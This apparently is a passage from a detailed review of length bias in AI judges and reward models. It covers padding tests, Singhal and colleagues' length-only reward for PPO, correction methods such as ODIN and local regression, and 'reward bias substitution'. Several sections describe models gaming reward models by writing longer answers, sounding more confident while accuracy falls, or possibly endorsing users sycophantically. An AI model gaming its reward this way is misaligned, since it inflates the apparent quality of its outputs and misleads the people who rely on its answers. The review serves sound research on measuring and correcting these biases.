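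Padding an answer that is known to be worse gives a clearer test, because the judge has a reason to reject the longer text. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used a model to lengthen the rejected answer in pairs with verifiable labels. The verdicts of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, remained 73.9% consistent without reasoning and 83.5% consistent with it. Some of the changed verdicts may not have moved towards the padded answer, since the judge's outputs also involved random sampling.

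Reasoning helped in that experiment, but in Soumik's it moved Claude and GPT-4o towards longer answers. This may be because the experiments used different types of answer pairs. Reasoning can expose the faults of a longer answer that is worse, but when both answers are correct, there may be no fault to find, and the judge may count elaboration in an answer's favor. Soumik's combined prompt encouraged this by including completeness and depth of reasoning in its rubric.

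### More informative answers that are wrong

Judges can also reward content that is false. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* tested judges that compare two answers to a question about an image. It measured length bias with the accuracy gap described earlier, which is positive when a judge leans towards long answers. On the larger of its two benchmarks, the gap was +32.9 points for GPT-4o, +26.7 for Llama 3.2 90B, +19.3 for Phi-4-multimodal and +9.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

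The paper then replaced "longer" with "more informative", meaning richer in explanations, facts or examples, whether or not these were true. GPT-4o agreed with people on 85.3% of pairs when they preferred the more informative answer, but on only 26.3% when they preferred the less informative one. This 59-point gap is much larger than the gap for length.

To test whether length explained the gap, another step used GPT-4o to pad the shorter answer with repetition and wordiness, and kept only pairs that ended up within five words of each other. The informativeness gap fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points for GPT-4o and from 40.6 to 33.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so most of the bias remained when lengths were nearly equal. The padding may have made the shorter answers worse to read, which would exaggerate the remaining gap.

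This bias is a bigger problem for honesty research than a preference for filler. An answer with an invented specific detail can beat one that says "I don't know", even when both are the same length. Hu and colleagues' information mass doesn't distinguish invented details from accurate ones, because a false statement can have as much entropy as a true one.

### Judging outputs of thousands of tokens

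Most tests of AI judges use answers of a few hundred tokens. For *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,944 judging tasks with expert labels and outputs averaging about 9,250 tokens. The best combination of judge and prompt they tested agreed with the experts 67% of the time.

One study sorted each of six datasets into four equal groups by output length and measured the accuracy of four judges: Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6. Accuracy generally fell with length on one set of research reports, on scientific surveys and on long solutions that the judge had to mark as right or wrong. On a second set of research reports, accuracy peaked in the second-shortest group. It did not fall with length on creative writing, where some judges were more accurate on longer texts, and it showed no clear trend on medical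 reviews.

Lower accuracy on long outputs doesn't show that a judge prefers them, since it can make more mistakes in both directions. The length groups also contain different tasks, so the lower accuracy may reflect harder tasks rather than length. The survey dataset has only 82 instances, or about 20 per group.

One case does show a judge overrating a long answer. A user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation was uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long and mostly described general features of the software, with only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. Chen and colleagues call the answer's coverage superficial because little of its plentiful information addressed the question, and they attribute the overrating to this.

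### Which claims still hold

The general claim that AI judges prefer longer answers comes mainly from studies of judges from 2023 and 2024, such as the GPT-4 versions used with AlpacaEval. By mid-2025 it was true of only some judges, and changing the prompt could reverse the result for the same model.

The evidence on 2026 judges is more limited than it appears. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 2,391 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a standard test of judges. The correlation between length difference and verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. Norman and colleagues conclude that verbosity bias no longer needs to be a main concern in standard pairwise comparisons. They caution that they used only one prompt and switched off reasoning in models that normally reason.

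If better answers tend to be longer, a good judge's verdicts should correlate somewhat with length, so a correlation near zero could also mean that the judge undervalues useful detail. The correlations are surprisingly small even for unrelated quantities, since chance alone would typically produce values of around 0.02 in a sample of this size. Calculating the same correlation for the human verdicts would show how much to expect.

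None of the padding experiments described here used a judge released after mid-2025. Neither the older finding that judges generally prefer longer answers nor the claim that this preference has disappeared has been tested directly on newer judges with content held fixed. The 2026 work on long outputs gives more recent evidence that judges tend to mistake broad coverage for a good answer, but mainly in individual cases.

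## Reinforcement learning from human feedback with length as the only reward

A length bias in an AI judge distorts measurements, but in a reward model it also changes the model that developers train with it. Researchers had noticed since at least 2020 that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes answers longer, but mostly attributed this to the training algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the improvement from this training was due to the extra length. In one experiment, they replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length, and the resulting models beat the models they started from about as often as normally trained ones did.

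### The training pipeline

The reward model *R* learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which a person (or some substitute for a person) preferred. It uses the same Bradley-Terry model as Chatbot Arena's rankings, with single answers in place of AI models:

P(answer 1 is preferred) = logistic(*R*(answer 1) − *R*(answer 2)).

A score difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, so length can influence the scores if it is correlated with those preferences. In one of the datasets below, people preferred the longer answer in 59.6% of pairs. A reward model given only which answer was longer would fit those pairs best by scoring the longer one higher by ln(0.596 ÷ 0.404), or about 0.39.

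The next step uses an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which changes the language model in small steps so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity it maximizes is

*R*(answer) − *λ* × drift.

Drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the SFT model it started as. The penalty discourages the model from producing odd text that the reward model scores highly. Singhal and colleagues set *λ* to 0.04 in their standard runs.

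They trained LLaMA-7B, an open model from 2023 with 7 billion parameters, on three datasets that reward helpfulness:

- WebGPT has 19,600 examples of long answers to open-ended questions, with preferences from human raters.
- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical forums of Stack Exchange. The answer with more upvotes counts as the preferred one.
- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of conversational replies. A language model wrote both replies in a pair, with prompts that asked for a helpful one and an unhelpful one.

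### The reward gain at equal length

PPO raised both the reward and the length on all three datasets. To separate the reward gain from the increase in length, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers from before and after training by length into buckets 20 tokens wide. Within each bucket they subtracted the average reward before training from the average after it, then averaged these differences across buckets, giving more weight to buckets with more answers. The result is the *non-length reward gain*. Dividing it by the total gain gives the share that a shift towards longer answers doesn't explain.

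Suppose there are two length buckets. Before training, 80% of answers are short and score 0, and 20% are long and score 1, for an average of 0.2. After training, 20% are short and score 0.1, and 80% are long and score 1.1, for an average of 0.9. The average rises by 0.7, but the score within each bucket rises by only 0.1, so the non-length share of the gain is 0.1/0.7, or about 14%.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
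|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Non-length reward gain | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Non-length share | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Non-length share with a stronger drift penalty | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

On WebGPT, the model raised its reward almost entirely by writing longer answers. But the 2% figure is based on little data, because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths on WebGPT and Stack. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with *λ* raised to 0.12, which kept the WebGPT answers to an average of 120 tokens. The share of the gain not due to length rose to 15%, but the total gain was much smaller.

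The buckets also match answers by length without matching the questions. A 150-token answer was unusually long for the original WebGPT model, so the question probably needed a detailed answer. After training, 150 tokens was relatively short, so the question may have been simple. This difference could bias the estimate in either direction.

The output limit at least partly explains Stack's higher share. The evaluation capped answers at 256 tokens, and the trained model averaged 257 on Stack, so nearly every answer must have reached the limit. Singhal and colleagues note that the original answers were already close to it, which left little room to gain reward through length.

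### Rewarding length and nothing else

The non-length reward gain is based on the reward model's scores, which may not reflect quality. To compare the answers themselves, Singhal and colleagues used AlpacaFarm, a forerunner of AlpacaEval. It uses 12 simulated annotators, built on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and an older OpenAI model, to choose between two answers. By this measure, standard PPO beat the SFT model on all three datasets.

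They then ran PPO again with a new reward:

reward = 1 − |length ÷ *L* − 1|.

The target length *L* was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. On WebGPT, an answer of 156 tokens earns the full reward of 1, while answers of 78 or 234 tokens earn 0.5. The formula doesn't depend on the answer's content. Training still included the drift penalty.

Two further comparisons help interpret the result. One repeated the length-only training without the drift penalty. In the other, the SFT model wrote eight answers to each prompt without further training, and the experimenters kept the longest. The table gives each version's win rate over the SFT model, with the average answer length in tokens in brackets.

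| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no drift penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only models did as well as the standard ones, within the precision of the test. With 500 prompts per dataset, a win rate has a margin of error of about four points. On these datasets, the simulated judge detected little benefit from using a reward model trained on tens of thousands of preferences instead of a one-line formula based on length.

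On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest SFT answers out of eight samples were longer than the length-only model's answers but won only about half the time. This is evidence against the judge simply preferring longer answers, so the length-only training must have changed something besides length. On Stack, the longest SFT answers won 57% of the time, so a preference for length could account for nearly the whole improvement there.

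Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty is responsible. The easiest way to lengthen an answer is to repeat or ramble, but the penalty discourages this because the SFT model would rarely do it. The model may have to write more descriptive answers instead. The runs without the penalty fit this account, since they produced longer answers that won less often on WebGPT and RLCD. But the RLCD run also overshot its target by 43 tokens, so its poor win rate may partly reflect faulty training. Comparing against the longest of eight samples may also be unfair. If a model's longest answers tend to be incoherent, selecting them would hide a real benefit of length.

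Singhal and colleagues warn that the judge may have its own length bias, so they give more weight to the reward analysis. The standard and length-only models had similar win rates against the SFT model, but their answers may still have differed in quality. A head-to-head comparison or a check of factual accuracy might have revealed a difference.

### Fixes during PPO

Singhal and colleagues next tried to stop the growth in length with four changes to PPO: using the stronger drift penalty, leaving answers above a length limit out of training, reducing the reward as answers got longer, and rescaling rewards by their recent average and spread.

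The results were best on WebGPT. Rescaling cut the average length from 230 tokens to 128, and the resulting model still won 49% of comparisons with standard PPO. Leaving out long answers cut the average to 127 tokens, with a 48% win rate. The standard model's roughly 100 extra tokens per answer therefore barely improved its win rate, even though the judge may favor longer answers.

On the other two datasets, every fix that worked at all lost to standard PPO, with win rates of 41% to 46%. The explicit length penalty kept the reward from rising on WebGPT and Stack, and leaving out long answers did the same on Stack and RLCD. All the successful runs still produced longer answers than the SFT model and ended with less reward than standard PPO. Singhal and colleagues took this as a sign that the main cause was in the reward model.

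### Fixes in the preference data

The preferences favour longer answers only mildly. A rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with 55.7% of the preferences in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. The reward models favoured longer answers much more strongly. When Singhal and colleagues scored eight answers to each prompt, the average correlation between reward and length was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

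The researchers tried three changes to the reward model's training data. The first, balancing, removed pairs until the preferred answer was, for example, 20 tokens longer as often as it was 20 tokens shorter. The second kept only about half the pairs, those on which an earlier reward model had been unsure. The third added mismatched pairs, in which a poor answer to the right question was labeled better than a good answer to a different question. The table shows each reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences, followed by the correlation between its scores and length.

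| Preference data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Unsure pairs only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| Mismatched pairs added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation and left the reward model's accuracy barely above chance. This suggests that the model had learned little besides length, though some loss of accuracy was to be expected. If the held-out preferences also favour longer answers, a reward model that ignores length will score lower on them. Balancing also discards training data, which could itself reduce accuracy.

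RLCD is the more puzzling case because its correlation hardly changed. After balancing, length no longer predicts the preferred answer, but other features still can. If helpful replies contain more concrete detail than unhelpful ones of the same length, a reward model that learns to reward detail will still tend to score long replies higher. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

Singhal and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on how confident the reward models were about each training pair. For most pairs, the scores of the two answers stayed close throughout training, so the models had learned little from them. The confident predictions, both right and wrong, mostly favored the longer answer. A few easy pairs in which the longer answer is the preferred one may therefore shape the whole reward model.

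The most encouraging result came from Stack, where PPO with the balanced reward model won 57% of comparisons with standard PPO. Its answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than the SFT model's 203. A judge's preference for length can't explain a win by the shorter answers, but the token limit might explain some of it, because it cut off the standard model's answers while most of the shorter ones could finish. On RLCD, the balanced reward model won only 44% of comparisons.

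### Whether the objective matters

Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model on preferences about harmlessness alone. Its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and PPO with this reward didn't make answers longer. This makes sense because refusals are short and usually harmless. A safety comparison can therefore have a length bias in the opposite direction from a helpfulness comparison.

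Preference data that covers both helpfulness and harmlessness can still favor length. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on Anthropic's preference data for these two goals, then scored 4,000 outputs of an SFT model. Longer outputs tended to get higher scores. They include length as a confounder in their causal diagram and suggest that annotators may have leaned towards longer text. Their plot doesn't hold content fixed, so it can't show how much of the pattern is a bias.

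When Singhal and colleagues used DPO, which skips the separate reward model, average length still rose from 100 tokens to 164 on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. The increases were smaller than with PPO.

### Newer reward models

These experiments are partly out of date because the models were small even for 2023 and their answers, at most 256 tokens long, were far shorter than what current models write. Newer reward models behave differently, though some still have a length bias.

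*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) compared an older reward model, based on the small language model DeBERTa, with four recent reward models. For the first two columns of the table, a small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt. The figures are average correlations between reward and length among answers to the same prompt. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. The last column gives rank correlations for pooled answers to different prompts from RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models.

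| Reward model | AlpacaEval prompts | GSM8K | RewardBench 2, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.297 | 0.611 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | +0.030 | 0.369 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.134 | +0.022 | 0.267 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.005 | 0.296 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.024 | 0.465 |

The figures for single prompts matter most for training, since a model can change its answer to a prompt but not the prompt itself. They are far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found. Better reward models can't be the only reason, because even the old DeBERTa model reaches just 0.168 on the AlpacaEval prompts. The prompts and the model writing the answers must explain part of the difference.

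Some newer reward models are biased against long answers. Fein and colleagues had each model choose between a wrong solution to a mathematics problem and a correct one. The correct solution was either concise (171 words on average) or verbose (477 words). The DeBERTa model chose the correct solution much more often when that solution was verbose. Several of the newer models did so less often, and sometimes chose a concise wrong solution instead. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers curating the training data to remove the preference for length.

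Reward models trained on newer data can still score longer responses higher. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) trained a standard Bradley-Terry model on a recent preference dataset from Skywork, the developer of three of the models in the table. The model's scores correlated with length at 0.533 on RM-Bench, another test of reward models, although the paper describes the training data as having no explicit preference for length.

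### Newer training runs

A weak correlation can still have a large effect once a model trains against it. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models against Skywork Llama 8B using GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares answers to the same prompt. They also tested a variant that reduces the reward for longer answers, one of several later attempts to remove length from the reward. The table shows scores on two AI-judged tests, with average tokens in brackets. The Arena-Hard scores are not corrected for length, while the AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled win rates.

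| | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6 (1,139) | 40.1 (737) |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 85.8 (2,374) | 33.9 (1,993) |
| Qwen3-4B, length-scaled reward | 85.9 (1,377) | 44.1 (859) |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2 (1,171) | 50.2 (778) |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 90.6 (2,343) | 53.5 (1,670) |
| Qwen3-8B, length-scaled reward | 92.8 (1,178) | 55.8 (765) |

Ordinary GRPO doubled the length of the answers on Arena-Hard, much as PPO had on WebGPT. But the 8B model improved more when its answers stayed at their original length, so extra length wasn't necessary for the gain. This is the clearest contrast with the 2023 results, but we can't tell which change was responsible, because the language model, reward model, prompts and algorithm all changed.

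Ordinary GRPO raised the 4B model's score by 19 points on Arena-Hard but lowered it by six on AlpacaEval. AlpacaEval's length correction probably explains much of this disagreement, though the two tests use different prompts. The trained model's AlpacaEval answers were also nearly three times as long as before, so poor overlap in length may make the corrected score less reliable.

Training against the same reward model doesn't always produce much longer answers. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.2-3B's answers grew only from 192 to 204 tokens, but the training runs capped answers at 256 tokens, which left little room for growth. A length penalty then shortened the answers to 170 tokens. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions with short answers, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. The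 41% estimate is imprecise (95% interval 29% to 52%), and accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't fall. Still, shorter answers after a length penalty don't prove that the penalty removed only padding.

Neither of these studies repeated the run with length as the only reward, so we don't know how close a length-only reward would come to a current reward model.

Answers can also get longer without a reward model trained on preferences. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward came from a checklist of criteria, and answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Longer answers met more of the criteria that required something to be present, but length had essentially no relationship with the criteria that required something to be absent. The paper notes that its evidence is correlational and that longer answers also make more claims, each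 of which could be false.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on an open reasoning model, describes a rapid rise in output length during reinforcement learning from human feedback. Most of the increase was in the reasoning before the answer. The reward model scored only the final answer, so a direct preference for longer text can't explain that part of the increase.

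## Attempts to remove length from reward models

Balancing the preference data by length left one of Singhal and colleagues' reward models barely better than chance. Later methods keep the data and either change how the reward model learns from it or correct the model's scores afterwards. Most lower the correlation between reward and length. It is less clear whether they also improve the language models trained with them, and two papers from 2026 found that some corrections reversed the length bias or had harmful side effects.

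### Separate scores for quality and length

*ODIN* (2024) gives the reward model two outputs, a quality score *Q* and a length score *V*. Training fits the sum *Q* + *V* to the preference data in the usual way and adds the penalty

|corr(*Q*, length)| − corr(*V*, length),

where corr is the correlation across the answers in a training batch. The penalty is lowest when *Q* is uncorrelated with length and *V* is perfectly correlated with it. Preferences that length can explain therefore tend to end up in *V*, and *Q* has to account for the rest. Developers then discard *V* and train the language model on *Q* alone.

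The ODIN paper compares methods at equal length to allow for length bias in the AI judge. It plots judged score against average answer length for many models trained with different settings. At a given length, the best models trained with ODIN scored higher than the best ones trained with an ordinary reward model, even when the ordinary runs could also use a length penalty or a cap on the reward, which gave them more settings to search.

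These results are for Vicuna-7B, a model from 2023, and later attempts to reproduce them were less successful. Lamparth and colleagues describe two of these attempts in their survey of 30 papers on correcting reward biases. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (2025), Bu, Huo and colleagues found that a model trained with ODIN won 28% of comparisons with an ordinarily trained one and lost 31%. The two models roughly tied, but the ODIN model's answers were about a fifth shorter, averaging 206 tokens instead of 261. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (2026), Kim, Oh and Lee measured a length-controlled win rate of 12.2% with ODIN and 19.0% without it. But their ODIN model also did worse than the SFT model it started from, which suggests the training run failed.

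### Subtracting the reward that length predicts

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores of an existing reward model without retraining it. They assume that each reward is the sum of the answer's true quality and a bias that depends only on its length. To estimate the bias, they use local regression. For each length, this fits a line to the rewards of answers of similar length, giving the closest ones the most weight, and reads off a predicted reward *r̂*(length). The corrected difference between two answers is

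(*R*₁ − *R*₂) − (*r̂*(length₁) − *r̂*(length₂)).

Suppose a 2,000-character answer has a reward of 3.0 and an 800-character answer has 2.6. If answers of those lengths typically score 2.5 and 1.7, the gap expected from length is 0.8. Subtracting this from the actual gap of 0.4 gives a corrected difference of −0.4, so the shorter answer ranks higher.

The method takes little compute, correcting 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on one processor. It raised the average score of 33 reward models on RewardBench, a standard test, by 3.11 points. However, it assumes that true quality is, on average, unrelated to length. If longer answers in the data really are better, the regression removes that advantage as if it were bias.

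A related approach, called bias fitting, learns a curve relating length to reward and trains the reward model to be uncorrelated with that curve. Zhao, Cai and colleagues developed it after finding that reward stops rising with length beyond about 100 tokens, so a penalty proportional to length would punish long answers too much.

### Information-theoretic and causal penalties

ODIN's penalty uses a correlation, which only measures how well a straight line fits. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, from December 2025, uses mutual information instead. Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another, whatever the shape of the relationship, and is zero when they are independent. The method, called DIR, aims to maximize

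*I*(predicted preference; prompt and answers) − *λ* × *I*(predicted preference; which answer is longer),

where *I* is mutual information and *λ* sets the strength of the correction. Neither term is practical to compute exactly. The ordinary training loss stands in for the first. For the second, a small classifier learns to tell from the reward model's activations which answer is longer, and the reward model pays a penalty when its activations make this easy. The two take turns training.

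DIR achieved the lowest correlation between reward and length of the methods in the paper's comparison, but only lowered it from 0.533 to 0.468 on RM-Bench. Length still accounted for 22% of the variance in reward, down from 28%. The remaining correlation may not all be bias, since it pools answers to different prompts, and some prompts may call for answers that are both longer and better. In the training data, the preferred answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 versus 707 tokens, including the prompt).

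Causal methods try to train a reward model whose reward would stay the same if only an unwanted feature, such as length, changed. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) do this by penalizing differences in the distribution of rewards between groups of answers that differ in that feature. Lamparth and colleagues point out that equal distributions are necessary for this invariance but don't guarantee it.

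### Which biases persist in current reward models

Fein and colleagues tested a fourth type of correction on the same five reward models whose correlations with length they had measured. They averaged a reward model's final-layer activations over verbose correct solutions to mathematics problems, did the same for concise ones, and took the difference as a "length direction" *p*, scaled to length one. They then removed this direction from each answer's activations *h* before the model computed its score:

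*h*′ = *h* − (*p* · *h*) *p*.

The table shows how often each reward model chose a correct solution over a wrong one before and after this correction. The wrong solutions were about as long as the concise correct ones.

| Reward model | Concise correct: before | after | Verbose correct: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
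| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |

DeBERTa's 83.7% came entirely from its preference for length, since it did no better than chance once the correction removed that preference. The correction also recovered most of the accuracy that three of the four newer models lost on verbose solutions.

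On RewardBench 2, the same correction lowered DeBERTa's correlation between reward and length from 0.611 to 0.067 but raised the correlation for the other four models. Only the increase for AllenAI's model, from 0.369 to 0.441, was clearly larger than sampling error. Fein and colleagues consider the increases intended, because these four models had been penalizing verbosity. Before the correction, all four had positive correlations on RewardBench 2 even though they penalized long solutions in the controlled test. A developer who looked only at the correlation would have tried to lower it, which would have made the penalty worse.

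The correction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%, though AllenAI's model lost 1.9 points. Fein and colleagues call the corrected models non-inferior, but they allowed for a loss of up to five points.

The reward models also had biases other than length. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", their accuracy fell by 23 points on average. Removing an "uncertainty direction" almost eliminated this penalty. On questions they could answer correctly, the models favored agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time, depending on the model. This sycophancy was harder to correct, because removing a direction for agreement also made the models agree less with users who were right. All five models were also sensitive to the position of the correct option in a list, and to whether an answer resembled the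 style of particular language models.

### Choosing the best of 64 answers

Fein and colleagues also had each reward model pick the best of 64 answers per prompt, with and without a correction, reusing the answers from their correlation measurements. They compared their own method, using a length direction recomputed from AlpacaEval answers, with Huang and colleagues' local regression. The correlations in the table are averages of within-prompt correlations. The length-controlled win rates compare the corrected reward model's choices with its uncorrected ones, so 50% means no change.

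| Reward model | Correlation: uncorrected | direction removed | local regression | Win rate: direction removed | local regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.005 | +0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.134 | +0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | +0.065 | +0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
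| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | +0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

When answers to all prompts were pooled, local regression reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037, as intended. Among answers to the same prompt, it made the correlation negative for all the newer models. The pooled data include differences between prompts, since some questions both need longer answers and earn higher rewards. A correction based on the pooled pattern can therefore be too strong when comparing two answers to the same question.

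On school mathematics problems, by contrast, local regression strengthened the four newer models' preference for long solutions. This is probably because harder problems lead to longer solutions and lower rewards. Length then predicts a low reward across problems, and correcting for this favors the longer of two solutions to the same problem. With AllenAI's model, the share of chosen solutions that were correct fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The experiment used local regression at its standard strength, and tuning might have improved the results.

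Removing the length direction improved results overall, but the corrected choices of AllenAI's model lost to its uncorrected ones, even though its correlation with length moved almost to zero. On the mathematics problems, removing the direction raised DeBERTa's accuracy by 3.6 points and changed the other four models' accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

### What replaced length in a training run

A language model under a length correction still tries to raise its reward, and may do so through another flaw in the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues call this "reward bias substitution". Their main evidence is the training run with a length penalty described earlier, which used the reward

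*R* − *λ* × tokens ÷ 100.

At a penalty strength of *λ* = 8, an extra 100 tokens lowers the reward by eight points. The penalty applies during reinforcement learning and doesn't change the reward model, but it has the same form as subtracting a linear length bias. Lamparth and colleagues tested three penalty strengths, each with four random seeds.

| | *λ* = 0 | *λ* = 4 | *λ* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
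| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Correct answers abandoned when a user objected | 58% | 65% | 60% |

Calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, and the AUROC here measures how well stated confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Without a penalty, both stayed close to their values before training, so the penalty, not reinforcement learning in general, caused the deterioration. The changes at *λ* = 4 were mostly too small to distinguish from noise.

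Lamparth and colleagues argue that the model began earning reward by sounding confident instead of by writing longer answers. Hedges add words, and reward models score them lower, so dropping them raises the reward for both reasons. Fein and colleagues' results support the claim that reward models penalize hedging, since the reward model used in this run lost 27 points of accuracy when correct answers contained a hedge.

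The evidence for the substitution itself is weaker. Stated confidence rose by four points while accuracy fell by 15, so lost accuracy accounts for most of the increase in the gap between them. The experiment did not measure whether the trained model hedged less or whether its more confident answers earned more reward. The penalty may simply have damaged the model's ability to answer factual questions, which Lamparth and colleagues would call overcorrection. They also tested only one language model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

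Sycophancy is another possible substitute for length. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behavior were 125 characters shorter on average than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the post. A length penalty might therefore encourage models to endorse such behavior, but sycophancy did not clearly change in the training run.

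Tests on a fixed set of answers provably can't rule out side effects from correcting a reward. The proof constructs four starting models with identical measurements on those answers, even if the testers know each answer's true quality. Training with the same corrected reward then improves one model without side effects, improves another with a side effect, causes a harmful substitution in a third and overcorrects the fourth. To tell these outcomes apart, researchers have to examine what the trained model writes, including features that the correction did not target. None of the 30 papers in the survey reports enough to do this, and none measures the trained model's confidence.

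### When users want detail

The main objection to all these corrections is that length sometimes carries real information about quality. If true quality correlates with length at 0.5, for example, a score that is uncorrelated with length can correlate with true quality at no more than √(1 − 0.5²), or about 0.87, so the correction would make even a perfect reward model less accurate.

Bu and colleagues found such a loss in practice. According to Lamparth and colleagues, both length balancing and ODIN lowered overall accuracy on preference data and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favored the longer answer. In response, Bu and colleagues made the correction adaptive. Like ODIN, their reward model has separate quality and length scores, but it keeps the length score and multiplies it by a weight learned from the prompt:

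reward = *Q* + weight(prompt) × *V*.

A request for a thorough explanation can then get a high weight, and a request for a single fact can get a low one. The table shows how GPT-4o judged answers from language models trained with three corrected reward models against answers from a language model trained with an ordinary reward model, which averaged 261 tokens.

| Correction | Wins | Losses | Average tokens |
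|---|---|---|---|
| Length balancing | 25% | 45% | 125 |
| ODIN | 28% | 31% | 206 |
| Adaptive weight | 37% | 28% | 228 |

The adaptive method performed best, but the results also improve with answer length, so a judge with a length bias might produce the same ranking. Such a bias can't explain why the adaptive model beat the ordinary one, though, because the ordinary one wrote longer answers. Each figure comes from a single training run. The weight also depends on the quality of the preference data. If annotators overvalue length more on some kinds of prompt than others, the reward model may learn that too.

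A simpler compromise is to subtract only part of the predicted length effect. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing several fractions and measuring the quality of the model each one produces. If some fraction helps, the full correction was too strong, but if no fraction helps, the correction was probably removing useful information.

### Evidence from trained models

Of the 30 papers in Lamparth and colleagues' survey, 12 show that correcting the reward improves the language model by at least one measure. Five have evidence of a decline in some setting, and for two of these the evidence comes from the best-of-64 tests. For the other 13, the evidence doesn't isolate the effect of the correction on a trained model.

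Many of the gains are in length-controlled win rates. Compared with uncorrected rewards, training with DPO on Huang and colleagues' corrected rewards raised this score by about 9.5 points for two Llama configurations and 7 points for two Gemma ones. Bias fitting raised it in all seven settings tested while shortening the answers. Kim, Oh and Lee's causal method, which adds counterfactual pairs to the preference data, raised it from 19.0% to 37.2%. However, the length-controlled win rate still depends partly on length. Changing only the requested answer length moved one model's score between 23% and 29%. That range is smaller than the gains reported here, but most of these papers don't report how much their results vary between training runs.

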